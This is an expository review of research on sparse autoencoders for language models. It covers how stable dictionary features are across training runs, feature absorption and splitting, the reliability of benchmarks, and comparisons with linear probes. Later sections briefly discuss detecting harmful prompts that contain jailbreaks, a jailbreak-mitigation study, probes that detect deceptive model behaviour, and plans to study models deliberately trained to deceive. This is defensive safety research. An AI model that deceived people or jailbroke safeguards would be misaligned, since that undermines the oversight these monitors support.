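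GPT-2's predictions depend less on unstable latents than on stable ones. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions. The two groups also respond to different text patterns. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents use the word "substring" more often than those of stable latents (38.9% versus 11.3%) and "phrase" less often (4.1% versus 32.0%).

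Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether an unstable latent is missing from the other runs or whether those runs cover the same part of the space with different atoms. They found that the unstable atoms fill fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and that they fill nearly the same subspace from run to run. This fits the earlier example of points spread evenly around a circle, where any rotation of the atoms works equally well.

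To check that this could produce the pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. Its unstable atoms fill the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and two runs could easily share a region that large but have little in common within it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable latents may have other causes.

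As a practical remedy, they pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the 16,384 most repeatable ones. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. The method requires several training runs, though, so it doesn't show that a single run could do as well.

### Can one run predict the answer?

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning repeatable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with the same autoencoders trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstructions were already close to the 500-million-token reference after 5 million tokens, but only 2.2% of BatchTopK latents met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a shared latent. The share rose to 16.9%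 at 25 million tokens and 28.9% at 50 million. For L1 autoencoders it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

Agreement is much higher on a looser measure, which counts a latent if matching by encoder weights and matching by atoms give it the same partner, however low the cosine. At 5 million tokens, 66.6% of BatchTopK latents already met this standard. But two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. Much of the looser agreement may therefore come from the shared start. Paulo and Belrose suspected the same problem in a study that had matched Gemma Scope latents across layers, after they learned that every dictionary in that collection used the same seed.

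Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict without retraining which latents would reappear in other runs. They trained three runs of a TopK autoencoder with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M and gave a simple classifier six statistics from one run. They scored it by how often it ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. With all six statistics, the classifier scored 0.869. The best single statistic was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which scored 0.816. Activation frequency scored only 0.610.

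Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would be forced to find an isolated direction. A crowded latent could have passed the test only because the other run had several latents nearby, so they also compared activations. A stable latent and its match were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation with it. The classifier worked nearly as well on Pythia-160M without retraining. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, but only after they rescaled the statistics for that model.

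The share of latents that were stable fell from 64% with 64 active latents to 3.4% with 256. Most latents in the second case were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so a code with 256 active latents is hardly sparse.

All these seed comparisons used the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes runs easier to match, so agreement between fully independent runs may be lower.

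### What happens when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. This effect, called feature splitting, would be harmless if larger dictionaries only made finer distinctions, because researchers could then choose the level of detail they wanted.

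In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a dictionary's latents would be the basic, or canonical, units of a model only if the set were unique, complete and atomic. Atomic means that no latent breaks down into others. They tested completeness and atomicity on dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

Adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, tests whether the smaller one is complete. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller dictionary missed; if it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates information already there. For the GPT-2 dictionaries, a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the nearest existing latent roughly separated the two cases. The larger dictionaries contained both kinds of latent, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

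Some of the overlapping latents were close to several atoms in the smaller dictionary, which splitting alone doesn't explain. Suppose each input shows an object with one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents are enough, but each input needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine latents, one for each combination, each input needs only one, so the larger dictionary is sparser without containing anything new.

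Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first. The second autoencoder split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that larger dictionaries probably won't lead to canonical units, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

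Larger dictionaries also separated meanings that a smaller one had mixed. In one dictionary of 4,096 latents, a single latent was active both on mathematical transforms and on a question about the robots in the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for the mathematics, the films and electrical transformers.

These results are more compatible with the low agreement between seeds than they seem. A dictionary of 4,096 latents mostly holds common features, which tend to reappear. Most latents in a very large dictionary are rarer, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement among these.

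### Why "snake" can switch off "starts with S"

Splitting can also damage a latent that appears intact. Suppose a model has one feature for words starting with S and another for "snake", and their directions f₁ and f₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. The word "snake" always has both features, so its activation is f₁ + f₂, while the activation for an ordinary S-word is just f₁.

A dictionary with the atoms f₁ and f₂ describes both words perfectly, but "snake" needs two active latents. Now change the second atom to f₂ + δf₁, and let the encoder lower the first latent by δ whenever "snake" appears. The reconstruction is still perfect, because

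(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

If δ is 1, the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "snake", and the "snake" latent also represents the first letter. This is called feature absorption, and it reduces the number of active latents from two to one. The version of the L1 penalty described earlier, which multiplies each coefficient by the length of its atom, is 2 when δ is 0, 1.62 when it is 0.5, and 1.41 when it is 1. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves that for two such features the sparsity loss keeps falling as δ rises, as long as the more specific feature sometimes occurs.

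The result is a latent with a misleading label. Its strongest examples all start with S, and it is active on most S-words, but no one would guess the exceptions from the label. This may also be true of the main Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues found, which was inactive on some examples of the prefix "al-" where another latent was active.

Dorrell shows that the problem is in the objective and would remain with a perfect encoder. For two latents at an optimum of squared error plus L1, let θ be the angle between their atoms, and let m₂ be the second latent's average activation. Then −cos θ must lie within the range of values that

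a₂/m₂ − 1

takes on the inputs where the first latent is inactive. If the two features are independent and sparse, this range is wide enough to allow any angle. But "snake" never occurs without "starts with S". Whenever the first latent is inactive, a₂ is therefore zero and the expression is −1, which is possible only if cos θ is 1 and the two atoms point in the same direction. So a dictionary with separate atoms for a general feature and a special case of it can't be optimal if the special case is active only alongside the general one.

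More training data doesn't reliably help either. Ghosh and colleagues ran a standard test for absorption and found that autoencoders trained on less data often did better than those trained on 500 million tokens.

Absorption doesn't explain most of the disagreement between seeds, though. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier benchmark results in which absorption got worse with fewer active latents and longer training, but in their own runs both changes increased agreement between seeds.

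### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and co-authors introduced Matryoshka autoencoders in 2025 to remove the reward for absorption by changing the reconstruction error. Training divides the latents into groups. The first group must reconstruct the activation alone, the first two must reconstruct it together, and so on. Ghosh and colleagues used nested dictionaries of 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and 16,384 latents.

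Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "snake" is in a later one. Without absorption, the first group reconstructs "snake" as f₁, which leaves a squared error of 1. With full absorption, the first latent is inactive and the error is 2. The complete dictionary has no error in either case, so absorption now adds 1 to the total reconstruction error each time the word appears. Whether this outweighs the benefit of lower activity depends on the relative weights of the two terms in the loss. If both latents are in the same group, the nesting makes no difference and absorption still lowers the loss.

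The drawback of a Matryoshka autoencoder is that its training no longer minimizes only the complete dictionary's error. Some latents have to be useful in a small dictionary, even if a different set would be better in the large one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that, on artificial data, a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered slightly more medium-frequency features than the alternatives but missed some of the most frequent ones.

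### Data with known features

That artificial data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data. They then looked for the latent closest to each true feature.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

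This problem is hard because there are 32 features for every dimension. In the synthetic tests of Choi and colleagues, ordinary autoencoders recovered nearly all the atoms when there were four per dimension, but few when there were sixteen. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because TopK succeeded on the same equal-frequency data where the other three failed.

The result also complicates the evidence from retraining, because TopK did best here but was one of the least repeatable types in GPT-2. Apparently, a method can be good at finding true features when they exist in the form it expects and still learn different features from run to run on a real model.

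### Random directions and random networks

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether an autoencoder that had barely learned its directions would still do well on the usual scores. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B with part of the autoencoder held at or near its random starting point. They froze the atoms in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

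| Measure | With random constraints | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute without others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An interpretability score of 0.90 does not prove that a dictionary's directions are the model's features, which weakens much of the evidence from earlier studies that relied on such scores.

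These results do not show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. In the first two versions, half of the autoencoder could still learn freely. The third allows more learning than it seems to, because its atoms can turn a good part of the way towards the features they need to represent. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random atom starts nearly at right angles to any given feature. Turning it by 37 degrees lowers its cosine with its starting direction to 0.8, but can raise its cosine with the feature to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues claim only that the current measures are insufficient.

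Another control replaces the trained language model with one that has random weights. Heap and co-authors (2025) trained autoencoders on such transformers and still got latents with plausible automatic descriptions. This can happen because the input is still real text and a random network still gives different tokens different activations, so a latent can respond to one word or a few similar strings. An accurate description of a latent may therefore not be evidence of anything a trained model has learned.

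Repeatability does distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the stable latents mostly disappeared, although the descriptions still scored well. The trained model's stable latents therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned. They might still be combinations or fragments of the model's features, because an autoencoder can absorb or merge features the same way in every run.

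### Features that don't fit on a line

The discussion so far assumes that a feature is a single direction with a strength. Engels and co-authors (2024) found a group of latents in GPT-2 whose reconstructions of weekday names form a circle. A circle doesn't fit this assumption, because it takes up two dimensions and a position on it isn't a strength.

An autoencoder can only approximate a circle with separate directions. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle and one latent is active at a time. With 8 evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is 5.0% of the squared length. With 16 it is 1.3%, and with 32 it is 0.3%. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so splitting the circle further always reduces the error, and no finite number of latents gives a complete set of parts. Dorrell proves more generally that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, the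 objective gives every direction in the data its own latent.

Bhalla and co-authors (2026) argue that when a concept takes up several dimensions, several sets of atoms can describe it equally well, so different seeds should produce different sets. This would explain some of the unstable latents that share a subspace.

The encoder adds further assumptions. Hindupur and co-authors (2025) studied how the choice of activation function restricts the concepts that an autoencoder can extract. For example, the formulas given earlier imply that neither a JumpReLU encoder nor the TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues can have a latent that responds only to medium values along a line. A JumpReLU latent has a threshold, so it can respond only to large values along a direction. In the TopK encoder, multiplying the input by ten after subtracting the offset doesn't change the ranking of the latents, so the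 encoder selects the same latents for small and large values along a line.

Costa and co-authors (2025) replaced the single-pass encoder with matching pursuit, in which each choice of atom depends on the previous ones. This suits concepts that only make sense within another concept. Training still rewards absorption, however, because if the number of steps is limited, an atom for f₁ + f₂ describes "snake" in one step instead of two.

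### When could training find the right features?

Nelson and colleagues replace the assumption of a true dictionary with a weaker requirement that researchers can check on a real model. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data would give almost the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. The atoms can meet this requirement without being correct, but if the runs disagree, they can't all be correct.

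Their conditions are that the reconstruction is accurate, the data cover the space densely, the atoms occur in varied combinations, and atoms from different observed codes are distinct enough. To check distinctness, take two codes from the data and collect all the atoms active in either. For any coefficients z on those atoms, the squared length of the weighted sum Dz must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

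for some small δ (unrelated to the one in the absorption example). This is the restricted isometry property, limited to combinations that occur in the data.

In the "snake" example, these conditions require some pair of inputs whose codes share only the "snake" atom. If the dictionary keeps the two features separate, the conditions fail, because any two codes that share "snake" also share "starts with S". After absorption such a pair can exist, but the two atoms then have a cosine of 0.707, so δ must be at least 0.707 and the guarantee is weak at best.

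Nelson and colleagues used this analysis to modify the TopK autoencoder. Among other changes, they allowed negative coefficients, so a dictionary doesn't need separate atoms for opposite directions. The new versions had lower reconstruction errors and were more consistent from run to run.

Peng and colleagues assume that a true dictionary exists and prove that a learned dictionary too small to hold it recovers the most common features first. A feature is guaranteed to be recovered if its frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features that rank too low to fit. If frequency falls as the inverse square of rank, a dictionary with 131,072 latents is guaranteed to recover only on the order of the square root of that number, or about 360 features, ignoring the unknown constant. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the proof guarantees.

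They also prove that a large enough dictionary recovers both a general feature and its special cases. This seems to conflict with absorption, but their assumptions are different. They limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing L1, and the limit is high enough to include every true feature present. They also let the special case be stronger than the general feature. If "snake" could be much stronger than "starts with S", subtracting it from the "starts with S" latent would give a negative coefficient, which the autoencoder doesn't allow.

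To test this, they looked for latents that identify words by their first letters. For words starting with "a", the best latent got worse as the dictionary grew and then improved again at the largest sizes, as they had predicted. But the dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents. However, allowing more made the dictionaries less repeatable in the experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, so the limit can be too high as well as too low.

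According to the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, no dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer active atoms than the true one. Yet in the blue square example, the nine-latent dictionary needs one active latent where the true one needs two. The theorem doesn't apply because the example gives "blue" and "square" the same fixed strength every time, so all blue squares are a single point. If the two strengths varied independently, the blue squares would fill a two-dimensional region, which no finite dictionary could describe exactly using one active atom per input.

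So the answer for a real model depends partly on whether the strengths of its features vary separately. For Einstein they may hardly do so, since every mention of him could activate "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" in much the same proportions. A single atom would then reconstruct those mentions as well as three would, and the sparsity penalty would favour the single atom even if the model stores and uses the three parts separately.

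## Do dictionaries beat simpler methods in practice?

A dictionary can be useful even if its latents are not the model's own features. For example, a latent that is active on harmful requests can be used to detect them, even if it would not reappear in another training run. Since 2025, several groups have compared dictionaries with simpler methods on tasks like this.

The right comparison depends on whether the concept is known in advance. If it is, one can collect texts with and without the concept, record the model's activations, and calculate

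w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The match between w and a new activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model towards the concept. This method is called difference in means. A linear probe is similar, but it finds w by training a classifier. Both need labelled examples but no dictionary, so they are the natural methods to compare with a latent meant to detect or change a known concept.

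If nobody has named a concept yet, there are no labels to train a probe on, but researchers can still look through a dictionary's latents. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. For a known target, they want latents compared with supervised probes given the same information. They add that a reusable vocabulary of latents can support exploration beyond predefined tasks.

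### Classifiers on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded the last token's activation at layer 20. They then selected the 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope dictionaries whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

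When many methods are compared, some will do well on the test data by luck. The researchers therefore picked the method with the best score on separate validation data for each task, then checked whether including latents among the options improved the test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including latents slightly lowered the average test score.

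Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help most under difficult conditions, because a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. Latents did not improve results on average in any of these settings.

Latents often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because it isn't active on the French phrase. Latents vary in whether they work across languages, since the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude responded to several.

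Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents in detecting misuse related to biology. They had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which latents won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the rival classifiers still saw only the last token. Once the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to focus on, the share fell to 8.7%. (All three percentages match small counts, such as 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper gives 60 as the number.)

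In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team report that promising results for dictionaries kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also concede that classification may be the wrong place to look for a benefit, because even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve only slightly on an ordinary probe.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, even when a prompt contained a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training). They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The test set also contained prompts that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as a request to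 repeat a text in capitals.

A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts. No single latent could fit even the training set. Classifiers that used about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half the gap.

One reason is that the dictionaries lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on new kinds of prompts than one trained on the original activations, but only 0.001 lower on the training data. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no advantage.

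The comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because the team had first used latents to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, and it turned out that only the harmless prompts in the training data contained questions. A linear probe could have learned to rely on this difference and would then have done worse on new prompts.

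### Steering with 500 concepts

The other use of a latent for a known concept is to change what the model writes. Earlier work clamped latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and produced striking examples, but did not compare clamping with other methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published labels of Gemma Scope latents, with 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

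A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction, and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
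| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Using the training texts instead of the label to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionaries often contained a good detector, but the published label belonged to a different latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the weak result. However, counting words did about as well as the better-chosen latents, which suggests that these machine-written texts were easy to classify.

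A direction that detects a concept well in a model's activations does not necessarily make the model write about that concept when used for steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents, and choosing latents by how well they detect a concept slightly lowered their steering score.

### The reply to AxBench

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark was unfair to dictionaries. They relabeled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents with little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each site.

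With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's reported score for LoRA and matched it at several sites. Prompting still did better overall. On the rating of whether the output contains the concept, the gap between latents and prompting mostly closed, so the new labels describe fairly well what the latents do to the output. A random sample of the old labels again scored poorly.

The claim in the paper's full title, that dictionaries can outperform simple baselines, goes further than the evidence. The LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new, simpler concepts, and LoRA might have too. The 50 best matches per site also include only concepts for which the dictionary had a suitable latent, but someone who needs to steer a particular concept can't switch to one that the dictionary matches better.

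Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, and say that AxBench used a single strength for all. But Wu and colleagues' AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for each concept, so separate strengths probably don't explain the improvement.

Other results on steering are mixed. In a test that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on a dictionary's latents, although the two versions used different layers. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that partly suppressing latents controls concepts more precisely than intervening on the base model. This result favors latents over the model's own units, but it does not show that latents work better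 than a supervised direction.

### Can the benchmarks tell a better dictionary from a worse one?

A better dictionary might still outperform the simple methods, but researchers need a metric that can identify one. For years they mainly tried to lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether this had helped by comparing eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the L1 autoencoder to Matryoshka. Newer designs gave slightly better classifiers, but the trend was not statistically significant. The team conclude in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

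*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports a similar result for steering. It compares 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same model layer, using each in a defence against jailbreaks. Neither the number of active latents nor the unexplained variance reliably predicted how well a dictionary balanced safety against usefulness.

SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, offers several alternatives to reconstruction error. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of them. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed, so any variation was noise. Two dictionaries tested once each must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The table gives some of his results.

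| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One-latent classifiers, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| One-latent classifiers, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one classifier but not others, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

As reported earlier, cosine scoring improved one-latent classifiers on Qwen3-8B by nearly 15 points, far more than this noise could explain. BeFOND's 1.5-point lead over the best autoencoder, also reported earlier, is less certain, unless its evaluation was less noisy than the five-dataset test or averaged several runs.

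Chanin also tested dictionaries at several points during training. On the last two tests in the table, run with 500 latents, scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. He recommends dropping both tests. He then trained four similar Matryoshka variants, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures showed a reliable difference between the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each starting point.

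Reconstruction error consistently distinguishes dictionaries, but it is weak evidence of how useful they are. Most tests meant to measure usefulness can't distinguish similar dictionaries. The most reliable exception is the test of one-latent classifiers on 113 datasets from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. The audit therefore gives no reason to doubt their negative result.

Smith and colleagues point out another problem with scores for automatic descriptions, which usually average over all latents equally. A dictionary could have a few unreadable latents that do all the reconstruction, while nearly all the others each respond to just one pair of neighbouring words. It would score very well, even though a reader could not interpret the latents active on a typical text. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active.

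### Finding what nobody was looking for

The question-mark latent shows how a dictionary can help with discovery. Smith and colleagues had labels for harmful and harmless prompts, but didn't know that the two groups differed in punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar difference in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that separated the two groups well was active mainly on full stops, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with one.

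One latent also helped reveal labelling errors in a well-known dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent seemed to detect bad grammar, and many of the sentences where its output contradicted the labels really were ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the original label on 25% of them. On the wrongly labelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels.

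But researchers could have made the same discoveries with an ordinary classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate human from ChatGPT text, then ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it was most active on punctuation. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset. This works because both datasets came with labels, and only the reason for the difference between the classes was unknown. The dictionary's advantage here is mostly convenience. Its latents already have descriptions, and it can show several differences separately, while a classifier combines them into one direction.

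### Matching mathematical statements

The clearest recent success for dictionaries comes from a task that uses no labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) took mathematical problems written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and looked for the same problems in three other proof languages. They removed names, proofs and comments so that problems could be matched only by their mathematics.

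Their method runs Gemma 2 9B on each statement, encodes every token with a Gemma Scope dictionary, and averages the codes. It then multiplies each latent's value by

log(N/(1 + number of statements on which the latent is active))

where N is the number of statements. With 1,000 statements, a latent that is active on 999 of them gets a weight of 0, and one that is active on 9 gets 4.6. The best match is the statement whose weighted code has the highest cosine similarity. Search engines have long weighted rare words in the same way.

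The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 when the correct statement comes first, ½ when it comes second, and so on.

| Method | Isabelle | Metamath | HOL Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the text itself | 0.825 | 0.615 | 0.741 |
| Original activations | 0.912 | 0.210 | 0.539 |
| Random dictionary, weighted | 0.865 | 0.146 | 0.349 |
| Trained dictionary, unweighted | 0.882 | 0.095 | 0.493 |
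| Trained dictionary, weighted | 0.961 | 0.661 | 0.898 |

The random dictionary had as many latents as the trained one and the same sparsity, but it did worse than the original activations on every task. It is a stricter control than the partly frozen autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues, which could still learn something and scored almost as well as trained ones. Both the trained latents and the weighting were necessary here. Giving rare directions more weight helps only if the directions separate what is specific to a statement from what all statements share. Yang and colleagues also tried a similar weighting on the original activations, which did worse than their method on most tasks.

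The method's largest gain was on Metamath, where it beat the original activations by 0.45 but plain text comparison by only 0.05. On HOL Light, it beat text comparison by 0.16. Yang and colleagues also matched computer code, database columns, and terms from knowledge graphs and medical vocabularies. The method beat Gemma's original activations on all 12 tasks, but the margins were smaller with Llama 3.1 8B, and on code it did about as well as counting words.

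Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained to find matching texts, did better on the mathematics, scoring between 0.97 and 0.99. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had seen these problems during training, but Gemma may have seen them too. Their method has the advantage of needing no matched pairs for training, so it is useful for two systems that nobody has aligned before. Users can also see why it chose a match. When it paired the category "trainstation" in one database with "RailwayStation" in another, 93% of the similarity came from two latents, one for railways and one for stations.

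### What developers use dictionaries for

After these experiments, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they would put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders for the time being. Besides their own result, they cited the studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, and a test by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat latents at detecting deceptive behaviour. They argued that if dictionaries were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they win. They planned to work instead on comparing versions of a model, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason before answering.

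They kept dictionaries to explore failures that nobody understands, and were impressed by how well linear probes worked, since probes use little enough compute to monitor a deployed model for unsafe behaviour. The two methods can work together, as they did on the harmful prompts, where latents exposed a flaw in the data and a probe detected the prompts.

Researchers who use a dictionary for discovery need to compare it with other exploration methods, just as they need to compare one used for detection with a probe. In an auditing game, where researchers try to uncover what is wrong with a model, searching text by meaning was a good alternative to a dictionary. Barez and colleagues also cover several other ways to read a model's activations, including the Jacobian lens and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to describe activations in words.

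Google DeepMind did not abandon dictionaries altogether, and still released Gemma Scope 2 at the end of 2025.
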